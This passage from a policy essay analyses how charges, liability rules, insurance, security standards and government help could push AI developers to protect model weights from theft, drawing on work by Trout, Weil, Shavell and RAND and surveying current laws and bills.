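In theory, the best charge is the expected external cost, which is the probability of theft, S(z, v), times L_E. A developer that spends z on security then faces a total cost of:

S(z, v)L_P + S(z, v)L_E + z

If the developer pays a charge of S(z, v)L_E, its total cost is S(z, v)(L_P + L_E) + z. This is also society's total cost, so the level of security spending that minimizes one minimizes the other. (Strictly, the charge should use L_E − T, because the developer already counts the transfer T as its own loss.) The charge has to fall as security improves, because a fixed fee would raise money without giving the developer any further reason to guard its weights.

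The $5 billion security programme described earlier cuts the chance of theft from 80% to 40%, and a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and outsiders $50 billion. The charge would be $40 billion without the programme and $20 billion with it. The programme would therefore save the developer $20 billion in charges and $2 billion in its own expected losses, so the developer would buy it.

Even with the security programme, the developer would still owe $20 billion, which it might not be able to afford. The government could refund a fixed $20 billion regardless of the developer's security, so that it paid nothing with the programme and $20 billion without it. The developer would have just as strong a reason to buy the programme. But the full charge would also make it consider whether to train such a dangerous model yet, and the refund would weaken that incentive.

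The developer compares the charge with its own losses and the cost of security, so the regulator needs to know neither. It does need to know several other things:

| What the regulator must know | What anyone knows now |
|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders, L_E | Very uncertain; even its sign depends on assumptions about misuse and the AI race |
| Chance of theft at each level of security, S(z, v) | Testers can estimate it for ordinary attackers, but no public estimate exists for a state's top-priority operation |
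| How often capable attackers try, which affects v | Developers and intelligence services have some data; the public has almost none |
| Transfers, T | Probably small if a state uses the copy secretly, and larger if a commercial rival does |

A regulator can get L_E badly wrong and still do a lot of good if each dollar of security reduces the risk a little. In the earlier example of a company with a private loss of $400,000 and a γ of 100, society's cost is $16.2 million without a charge and $3.1 million at the best level of security spending. If the regulator set the charge as if γ were 10, the company would spend $431,000 on security and society's cost would be about $5.3 million. A charge ten times too low would therefore achieve more than 80% of the possible saving.

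With an all-or-nothing programme, a charge that is too low may have no effect. The developer in the $5 billion example would buy the programme only if the charge covered more than $7.5 billion of the outsiders' losses. A charge based on $10 billion of harm would therefore work as well as one based on the full $50 billion.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run. In return, the government would cover disasters too big for private insurers. To estimate the risk, officials would assess how bad each disaster would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents expect 10% of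 the others to call a disaster likely and 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus. Because developers have a reason to play down the danger, the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear plants used to pay for government cover because they were based on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. His own proposed fee could have a similar flaw. He suggests basing it on the computing power used in training, and his sample question for the expert survey mentions computing power but not security. Better security would lower a developer's fee only if the experts estimated each developer's chance of theft separately, which would be hard while developers keep the details of their security secret.

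### Lawsuits over stolen weights

Courts don't have to predict the harm, because they can measure it after it happens. But *Regulating Cyber-Security* (Sales, 2013) observed that companies face little risk of liability to people harmed by attacks on their systems. SolarWinds' settlement, for example, paid only the company's shareholders.

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In principle, care is reasonable if spending one more dollar on it would prevent less than a dollar of harm. By that test, a developer that refused to spend $5 billion to prevent an expected $20 billion of harm to outsiders would be negligent. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that in practice courts mostly compare a company with the best practices of its industry. If no AI company can stop a state from stealing its weights, a developer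 that fails to do so may still seem careful. The negligence rule would then bring the worst developers up to the usual standard without raising that standard.

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. The law already applies this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares AI development to these activities, and he wants courts or legislators to extend the rule to advanced AI. This would remove the argument over what other companies do and give the developer a reason to find protections that no court would have thought to require.

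The comparison fits an accident better than a theft. If a burglar steals the tiger and sets it on someone, a court might hold only the burglar responsible, because courts often find that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. They may make an exception if the crime was foreseeable and the defendant should have guarded against it. AI developers have published policies about the theft of their weights, so they could hardly call it unforeseeable. It would be harder to hold them responsible for what a second criminal did with a copy the first thief had leaked.

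Legislators could state in advance that developers can be held liable for harm done with a stolen model. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the nuclear industry's rules on the chain of causation set a precedent for holding operators liable when their security is inadequate.

Even then, victims would have to prove that the stolen model caused the harm. A hospital whose records a gang had encrypted would need to show that the gang used AI, that the model was the stolen one, and that a free model wouldn't have been enough. Suppose that, in cases where the stolen model was to blame, victims could prove the use of AI half the time, identify the model in 40% of those cases, and rule out a free model in half of what remains. They would win only 10% of the cases in which the stolen model was to blame.

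### Harm that victims can't trace

Let d be the fraction of cases that victims trace to the developer and prove. With ordinary damages, the developer expects to pay only S × d × L_E. If d is 10% and the harm is $50 billion, it expects to pay $5 billion per theft and ignores the other $45 billion. To deter fully, courts would have to multiply damages by 1/d, which is 10 in this case:

S × d × (L_E/d) = S × L_E

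The result is the same as the ideal charge, but the court needs to know d, which depends heavily on the thief. The values of d in this table are guesses, and the harm is $50 billion in each case.

| Thief | d | Damages needed when victims win |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal who publishes the copy | 50% | $100 billion |
| Gang that keeps the copy to itself | 10% | $500 billion |
| State that uses the copy secretly | 1% | $5 trillion |

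The developer can also influence d. If courts always multiply damages by 10 and a developer halves d from 10% to 5%, its expected bill halves although its weights are no safer. It might do this by keeping fewer records, or by not training its model to recognise a secret passphrase that would identify a stolen copy. Trout gives destroying records as an example of how a company can reduce its liability without reducing harm.

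Lawsuits are therefore more likely to improve security against criminals than against states, because criminals' victims know they have been attacked. If nobody would ever discover a theft, no multiplier on damages would give the developer a reason to prevent it.

### Harm larger than the company

A company that could owe more in damages than its assets are worth is partly judgment-proof, and the damages it couldn't pay don't deter it. The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard analysis of this problem in 1986.

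Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and the theft of its weights could cause $5 trillion of harm to others. Victims could collect at most $1 trillion, so the developer ignores the other $4 trillion. A security measure that cuts the chance of such a theft by one percentage point saves outsiders an expected $50 billion but saves the developer only $10 billion. If the measure costs $20 billion, the developer rejects it, even if it is strictly liable and victims could always prove their case.

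A negligence rule could work better here, provided the court required the right measure. Suppose the measure cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 2%. Under strict liability, the developer's expected bill falls from $30 billion to $20 billion, which is not enough to justify the measure's $20 billion cost. Under negligence, the bill falls from $30 billion to zero, because a developer that has taken the required care owes nothing, so the developer buys the measure. This depends on the court requiring a protection that other developers may not have, and courts tend not to do that.

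The problem is much smaller for ordinary disasters. In his 2025 article, Trout asked which developers could survive damages of $20 billion, which he considered the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought damages of that size were very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could quite possibly bankrupt several start-ups. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and thought it might survive by raising more money. Anthropic has since raised far more than $20 billion in its share sale, so it can better afford such damages now.

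Trout had treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, and his own result surprised him. He now thinks other distortions matter more, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that also benefits competitors. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. That is a guess about two people, but it suggests that being able to pay for accidents isn't enough to make a company careful.

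### Weil's punitive damages

No one can collect damages from a developer after a catastrophe that destroys it, the courts or most of the victims. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting them earlier. When an AI causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer risked.

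For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a theft that causes $1 billion of provable harm, and a 0.1% chance of one that causes a $10 trillion disaster, after which nobody could collect anything. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion. To make the developer bear that cost through the smaller cases, the punitive damages in each must be:

(0.001 × $10 trillion)/0.1 = $100 billion

The developer's expected bill is then 10% of $101 billion, or $10.1 billion. If better security halves both risks, it saves the developer about $5 billion, compared with $50 million under ordinary damages. The proposal could therefore lead a developer to spend money on preventing a disaster even though it would never have to pay for the disaster.

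This approach could also backfire. If the developer halved the chance of the smaller case without reducing the risk of disaster, it would still save about $5 billion unless the court noticed and doubled the punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that companies might suppress the smaller cases, which serve as warning signs, without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to reduce the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk.

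Weight theft seems to meet this condition better than many other AI risks. Better security makes theft less likely both by a criminal who would cause $1 billion of harm and by one who would cause a disaster. Theft meets the condition less well if criminals cause the smaller harms and a state poses the catastrophic risk, because security that stops criminals may do little against a state.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout raised four objections:

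- Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process.
- Small harms that reliably indicate the risk of a catastrophe may be hard to find.
- Judges and juries would estimate the connection inconsistently and without all the available information.
- Developers might respond to such an indirect signal by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety.

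The first objection is serious in the United States, where the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the example, they are 100 times the compensation. The other three are partly objections to any estimate of catastrophic risk. Trout's survey would be subject to the same uncertainty, though it could draw on more experts.

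Weil accepts that his proposals are controversial. According to his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, most objections come from people who doubt either the risk of an AI catastrophe or the proposals' chances of adoption. Other scholars argue that lawsuits should only fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for others. He also wants compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

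### What insurers cover and what they charge

An insurer that covers harm to outsiders has a reason to care about that harm. If the premium equals S times the covered harm, it works like the ideal charge, and the developer pays it before any theft. But if the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, insurance makes the problem worse, because the insurer pays for the harm and the developer saves nothing by preventing it.

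Weight theft is poorly suited to insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies criteria derived from Baruch Berliner's classic 1982 list, including whether losses occur at random, whether they have a maximum, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer. Thieves choose their targets, a leaked model could cause almost unlimited harm, and the developer knows far more about its own security than any insurer does. Insurers also have no past claims from which to calculate a premium.

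According to Trout, few insurance policies explicitly covered AI risks at the end of 2025, although that was beginning to change. Insurance brokers expected existing liability and cyber policies to pay for most of the small accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot's false statements. But insurers were adding exclusions for AI, and the insurance data company Verisk was preparing standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

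Catastrophes were mostly uninsured already. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer might therefore refuse a claim after a foreign government used a stolen model to attack a power grid. Trout estimated from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a leading developer might cost 6–10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expected the market to fail if a law required much more than $500 million of cover.

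These limits leave little room to reward security through lower premiums. Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of cover for 10% of the limit, or $200 million a year. Even if perfect security reduced the premium to zero, the developer would take 25 years to save the $5 billion that the programme costs. A discount might pay for better passwords and monitoring, but not for defence against a state.

Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that doesn't take certain precautions, as some cyber insurers do with companies that don't use multi-factor authentication. If insurance were compulsory, the threat of refusal could be a much stronger incentive than a discount, because a developer without cover couldn't legally operate. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could judge the technical risks of individual AI companies. They expect premiums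 to depend on simpler things, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Trout replies that even crude premiums could discourage companies from deploying AI too widely. But such premiums would do little for the security of weights, since a developer would pay the same however well it guarded them.

### When attackers respond to insurance

Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017) found in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* that insurance can reduce total spending on security even when the premiums are fair. In their model, as in the related one by Pym and colleagues, hackers attack only if they expect a profit. Cautious companies without insurance spend extra on security because they fear a large loss. Insurance removes that fear, so they spend less, attacks become more profitable and more hackers attack.

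An insurer with no competitors doesn't solve this, and might prefer that companies stay at risk. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing $100 million and would pay $12 million to avoid the risk. The insurer can charge $12 million, expecting to pay $10 million in claims and keep $2 million. If security became so good that hackers gave up, the company would have no reason to buy insurance and the insurer would lose its profit. Massacci and colleagues find that such an insurer may therefore require too little security.

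Trout reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about monopoly. He argues that an insurer with no competitors has more reason to fund safety research, because rivals can't benefit from it for free. He cites a study of Swiss housing insurance and the experience of the nuclear industry. But thieves choose their targets, unlike house fires, so this evidence may not apply to theft. Compulsory insurance would help, since customers would have to keep buying even if attacks stopped.

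Massacci and colleagues exclude highly targeted attacks from their model and note that these usually fall under national security. A state that wants a particular frontier model is unlikely to care whether the developer has insurance. A criminal who planned to demand a ransom for not publishing the weights might care. Trout makes a similar point about kidnapping insurance, which may encourage kidnappers by making them more confident of payment.

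### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover nuclear power stations. To encourage private investment, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what an operator could owe the public after an accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Operators must arrange cover in two layers.

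The first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each site, which is a lifetime limit according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. The second is a pool that operators pay into only after an accident. The maximum payment is $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or about $15 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Together, the two layers provide up to $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the maximum payment to $165.9 million per reactor and the combined coverage to about $16.3 billion.

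*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the government as a third layer that covers any harm above these amounts. But the law doesn't guarantee such payments for commercial reactors, and leaves Congress to decide what to do. The Paris Convention requires less total cover for European operators. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimums as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from governments jointly.

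The payments give an American operator little reason to be careful. The owner of a single reactor that caused $15.5 billion of damage would pay at most $165.9 million into the pool, or about 1% of the damage, although it would also lose its power station. Inspections probably do more to encourage care. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts its premiums based on the results.

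Operators also watch each other, because a serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts how the institute once got a company's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the company's board and the public regulator about warnings the two had ignored.

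### Trout's plan for AI

Trout wants to adapt this system to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be strictly liable. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance. Strict liability would remove most arguments about fault, while the other features would make the risk easier to insure.

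He suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. He also wanted the cap to be well above what a developer could pay. A cap can no longer meet both aims, because a developer worth $1 trillion might be able to pay five times $200 billion. A $200 billion cap would excuse that developer from damages it could afford.

In his 2025 article, Trout would require the insurance only of the few developers at the frontier, and only for named catastrophic risks. The cover would be at least about $2 billion and could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Developers couldn't satisfy the law by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government would make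 insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

A shared insurer could help with the weakest-link problem, in which a state steals from whichever developer has the worst security. Suppose five developers agreed to split the cost of any theft equally, up to $15 billion. Each would owe up to $3 billion if another's weights were stolen, so each would want to inspect the others' security. But a careless developer would also pay only $3 billion if its own weights were stolen, so the insurer would need to charge it more or threaten to withdraw its cover.

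A mutual might still not demand defences against states. The developers that own it would pay for both the claims and the security, so they would want only measures that save them more than they cost. With $2 billion of cover, they would not want a $5 billion security programme. An insurer that the developers didn't own could demand more, because it wouldn't have to pay for the security. Weil prefers insurance that pays only after the developer has used up its own assets, which keeps the developer's own money at risk. But for a company worth $1 trillion, an extra $20 billion of cover would raise the maximum victims could collect by just 2%.

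Trout's plan would also need a rule on whether harm from a stolen copy counts. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that disputes may arise over what qualifies as an AI incident. A reactor accident happens at a known site and is hard to hide, whereas a thief may use stolen weights secretly in another country for years. A victim who never learns about the theft can't make a claim, however clear the law is. Before any theft, though, an inspector can visit the developer and find that too many employees have access to the weights, and an insurer can refuse to renew the policy until that changes.

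## Security set by law or supplied by government

An insurer can demand better security before a theft, but only as much as its own possible losses justify. A government can go further by requiring a certain level of security or by supplying some of the protection itself. Neither approach depends on a victim discovering a theft and proving who was to blame. So far, though, governments have mostly required developers to describe their security rather than reach a particular level.

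### When a standard works better than a price

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

The main argument for relying on lawsuits is that a developer knows its own systems better than any official does, so it is better placed to choose precautions, although an intelligence agency may know far more about the thieves. The argument for rules is that a theft could bankrupt the developer, leaving it unable to pay full damages, or stay hidden, so that nobody sues. Running costs don't clearly favour either approach. A government has to pay inspectors every year even if nobody attempts a theft, but it would have only a handful of frontier developers to inspect.

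In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argued that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together. For example, suppose each of two developers can buy a basic security package for $1 billion and add an advanced one for a further $4 billion. Each package cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost outsiders $16 billion if it happened at one developer and $100 billion at the other, but the regulator can't tell which is which. The table shows the harm prevented minus the cost of security, leaving out the developers' own losses.

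| Government policy | Net benefit if courts make developers pay half the harm | Net benefit if courts make them pay 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Require nothing | $15 billion | $0 |
| Require the basic package | $15.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Require both packages | $13.2 billion | $13.2 billion |

A modest standard is best when courts work fairly well, because the more dangerous developer will buy the advanced package to avoid damages and the less dangerous one can choose not to. If courts hardly work at all, which is more realistic for theft by states, a strict standard is better, even though it makes the less dangerous developer spend $4 billion to prevent $1.6 billion of harm.

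A government could also charge developers for the expected harm and let them decide how much security to buy. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when such a price is better than a fixed quantity, which here means a required level of security. The regulator doesn't know exactly what security will cost. If it costs a developer more than expected, the developer will buy less than the regulator planned under a charge, but the same amount under a standard.

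Let b be the rate at which the benefit of each extra unit of security falls, c the rate at which its cost rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about costs. The expected advantage of the charge over the standard is:

σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

When σ² and c are both 1, the standard is better by 1.5 units if b is 4, and the charge is better by 0.375 units if b is 0.25. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that a government can use the same comparison when other jurisdictions also regulate, if the jurisdictions' uncertainties are independent.

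Under the formula, the size of a possible catastrophe doesn't favour a standard over a charge. If a theft would cost outsiders $10 trillion, cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth $100 billion, whether it is the first point or the twentieth. Because the benefit of each point doesn't fall as the risk shrinks, b is zero and the formula favours a charge. Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't affect the choice either, as Bourany (2023) notes in *Price vs Quantity*, a set of lecture slides. A regulator that misjudges the harm will set either a charge or a standard at the wrong level.

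The case for a security standard over a charge is stronger when a state will steal model weights from whichever of two laboratories is less secure. If one laboratory pays the charge instead of improving its security, the state can steal from it, and the other laboratory's spending on security does not protect the rest of society. A standard prevents this by requiring both laboratories to improve.

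A charge is also harder to apply than a standard, because nobody can measure the chance that a state's top-priority operation will succeed. An inspector can check whether a developer has isolated its network, but not how much this reduces the risk, so a standard may force developers to buy expensive measures that don't work. For a rare, very large loss, the better reasons to prefer a standard are that thefts may stay hidden, developers may be unable to pay, and one careless laboratory can undo the work of the rest.

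### Security rules in other industries

Researchers at RAND studied how American industries get companies to protect things that matter to other people. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules for chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. It also draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, relatively few of whom worked at AI developers at the time. The researchers found too little public data on security performance to conclude which rules worked best, so their study is more useful for avoiding known mistakes than for choosing the best rules.

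They concluded that a working system needs four elements: an organisation with enough authority and staff, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and a way to enforce it. A weakness in any of them can undermine the rest.

The electricity industry's reliability council ran voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them until Congress gave the council power to penalise violators in 2005. The Department of Health and Human Services had the authority to enforce its rules but too few staff. It oversees how more than a million organisations handle patient data, and at one point it had just 60 investigators.

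Requirements can be detailed instructions or general goals. Detailed instructions are easier to check, but companies may follow them without thinking about how a thief would get in. A goal, such as preventing a capable state from obtaining the weights, lets a developer choose the best method, but the inspector has to judge whether that method is good enough. Several of the systems mix the two. That seems sensible for AI, because nobody yet knows exactly which measures would stop a state.

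The evidence on checking compliance is clearer. The Department of Defense used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found some that had not set up multifactor authentication and were managing known vulnerabilities badly. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Regulators should not assume that AI developers that report on their own security are more careful than these contractors, although they may be.

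Regulators rarely use their harshest penalties and usually give a company time to fix the problem first. This is reasonable when a document is missing, but a thief needs only one successful attempt to steal a model's weights, so a regulator might have to order a developer to take a badly protected model offline at once.

### Chemical plants and nuclear power stations

Chemical and nuclear sites resemble AI developers in that the worst harm from a security failure would fall on the public. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, any site with enough of certain dangerous chemicals had to assess its weaknesses and show how it would meet 18 security standards. Sites could choose their own measures, but the government reviewed their plans. Sites also had to check people against a terrorism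 database. The checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access.

Such rules make a company pay for protection even if a theft would cost it little. Mitch and colleagues give no figures for how much the rules raised spending at chemical or nuclear companies, so we can't use these industries to predict an AI developer's security budget. Companies may also respond in ways that don't appear as security spending. A site could escape the rules by storing less of a dangerous chemical, and an AI developer could similarly keep fewer copies of its weights.

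The chemical programme also shows how government attention can fade. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for these sites, and some of them found it no longer relevant. The department's legal authority to enforce the standards expired in 2023. An AI regulator would have to revise its requirements far more often.

Nuclear operators face a stronger threat, because they can't run a reactor without a licence and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke it. A $10 million fine would barely affect an AI developer with $60 billion of yearly revenue, but a one-month suspension would cost it $5 billion in sales, as much as the whole security programme in the earlier examples.

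### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these findings to develop four options for the United States. The security levels in the table are their suggested starting point.

| Option | Who would take part | Security against theft | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Every developer above a set amount of training computation | Roughly SL3 to SL4 for the riskiest models | Highest cost to companies |
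| Approval for federal use | Developers that want government work | Up to SL5 for models that handle secret data | Developers can decline the work |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Whatever the members agree | Weak reasons to join or to set strict rules |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Developers that want help | No common level | Uneven protection |

Even the compulsory option would require less than SL5. It would be meant to stop states' routine operations, but perhaps not their top-priority ones. This fits Gekker and colleagues' view that SL5 would need government support. The approval scheme goes up to SL5, but mainly to prevent tampering with models that the government relies on for intelligence or military decisions. A developer that does no such work for the government could ignore the scheme.

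The compulsory option would sort models by the computing power used to train them, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶ operations. Regulators can check computing power more easily than they can measure danger. But developers need less of it each year to train an equally capable model, so a fixed threshold would start to miss models as capable as the ones it was designed to cover.

Its suggested fines may also be too small. They start at $10 million for a critical violation, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continues, up to a cap such as 2% of yearly revenue. For a developer with $60 billion of revenue, the cap is $1.2 billion. The $5 billion security programme in the example is worth only $2 billion to the developer, so the developer would save $3 billion by not buying it and would rather pay the fine. The regulator's proposed power to halt training or deployment would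 therefore matter much more than the fines.

Industry certification has worked best where companies hurt each other. Payment card companies wrote their own rules after widespread fraud had cost the industry money. AI developers would have less reason to write strict rules about harm that mostly falls on the public. They may also worry that competition law forbids them to agree on standards, which Sales described as an obstacle for cybersecurity in general. He still wanted companies to help write the rules, and their technical knowledge would be hard to replace. The government could let developers draft the standards but keep the final decision for itself.

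### What current laws require

To judge a law on stolen weights, it helps to ask whether it requires a level of security or only disclosure, whether it covers attacks by states, who checks compliance, and how the penalty compares with the harm to outsiders, L_E.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a level of security. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". By default, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having systemic risk.

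The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code doesn't list state attackers, but a developer that expects them would have to include them. Anthropic would find it hard to deny that it expects them, given what it has already published about such attackers. The Code also sensibly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, since stealing the less capable model would add little harm.

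California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the law sets no minimum level of security and gives the company a reason to promise less. Developers must report a theft to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report it.

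New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow California's approach more closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life.

| Law | Required level of security | Attacks by states | Who enforces it | Maximum fine as a share of $50 billion in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
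| EU AI Act | "Adequate", with no fixed level | Covered if the developer expects them, under the Code | European Commission | 3.6% (3% of yearly revenue, or $1.8 billion for a developer with $60 billion) |
| California SB 53 | None; the developer describes its own | The developer decides | State attorney general | 0.002% ($1 million per violation) |
| New York RAISE Act | None; the developer describes its own | The developer decides | State officials | 0.006% ($3 million for a repeat violation) |

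A regulator can fine a developer for breaking a security rule before any theft occurs, so the fine doesn't have to match the harm a theft would cause. It only has to exceed what the developer saves by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. Fines of $1 million to $3 million may be enough to make a developer file a report, but they are too small to make it buy a $5 billion programme. Even a European fine of $1.8 billion is less than the $3 billion the developer would save. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and that threat could be enough to make it comply.

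The American federal government has relied more on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a voluntary system in which developers give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it is not legally binding. An auditor could help by checking how a company guards its weights, if the company requests the check and acts on the results.

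Officials have sometimes acted more forcefully. The June 2026 order restricted who could use Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which led the company to switch them off. It did not require the company to protect the weights better, and a thief with a copy could have ignored it.

### Bills before Congress

Several proposals in Congress would go further than these voluntary measures, but none was law when last reported. S. 5601, which Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced on 29 September 2026, deals most directly with weights. It would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report at least every 90 days on how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of models, and to report any acute national security risk within 72 hours. In October the bill was before the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

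The bill would require disclosure of suspected as well as confirmed thefts, including espionage that has not hurt anyone yet, but it would not set a required level of security. It would apply to suppliers that have, or are bidding for, at least $100 million of Pentagon AI contracts and that either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. A developer could avoid the requirement by staying away from military work. Anthropic, for example, was not among the eight companies with which the Pentagon announced agreements in May.

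The American AI Security Act would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the bill on 10 November, and it went to two House committees. These tests could show which models most need protection. But a thief might take a model before the review starts. If the NSA kept its own copy, that copy would also need guarding, and the agency has already lost control of EternalBlue, one of its hacking tools.

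Representatives Harrigan and Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, MeriTalk reported. These standards would do little about stolen weights. The bill went to the House science committee.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, wrote in mid-September that the senators had not published a text. The duty of care might cover the theft of weights, but might not if it concerns only product design. The draft would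 also override state AI laws, so if the final version left out security, developers could have fewer duties than California and New York now impose.

### Help that only a government can give

A government can also provide security instead of requiring it. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and its provider can't easily limit it to those who pay. National defence is the usual example. Guarding a developer's weights is only partly a public good, since it also protects the developer's own lead. Information about foreign spies is a closer match, because telling a second developer about a planned attack doesn't make the warning less useful to the first. Sales suggested that companies report cyberattacks the way hospitals report infectious diseases, in return for subsidies and some legal protection.

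In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish argued that developers can't find out on their own whether their security could stop a state. They can hire testers to break into their systems, but those testers can't legally do everything a state would, such as planting spies among the staff or secretly tampering with a supplier's software. Government testers also work within the law, but they can use classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate.

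Government testers can also spend longer on a test than commercial ones. The American cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months testing a federal agency's defences, whereas commercial tests typically last two to three months, according to Mitch and colleagues. CISA and the NSA already offer some companies free tests. But government teams are short of staff, and CISA's team lost people in 2025. Developers may also hesitate to show their weaknesses to officials who could later regulate them. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the developer's own security team watches the attack as it happens and learns from it.

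Intelligence sharing could help developers that underestimate how often states try to steal from them. One industry interviewee told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical warnings, which companies can often get elsewhere, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend. A security team that receives too many warnings may miss the important one. Officials could share more assessments by giving some employees security clearances or removing the most sensitive details from reports.

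A government can check job applicants against records that no company can see. It could give the developer only a pass or fail result, as the US government does for some port workers. Full security clearances would be harder because they are open only to American citizens and are already backlogged. A limited check might cover foreign staff too, but outdated records could cause it to flag people wrongly, and Congress might have to authorise it first.

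Public money could also pay for technology that no developer wants to fund alone. Mitch and colleagues recommend government support for special hardware to hold weights and for large-scale trials of confidential computing. Once someone proves that these work, every developer could use them. This is probably the easiest kind of public spending to justify, because it would lower the cost of any later standard.

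### Whether public help replaces private spending

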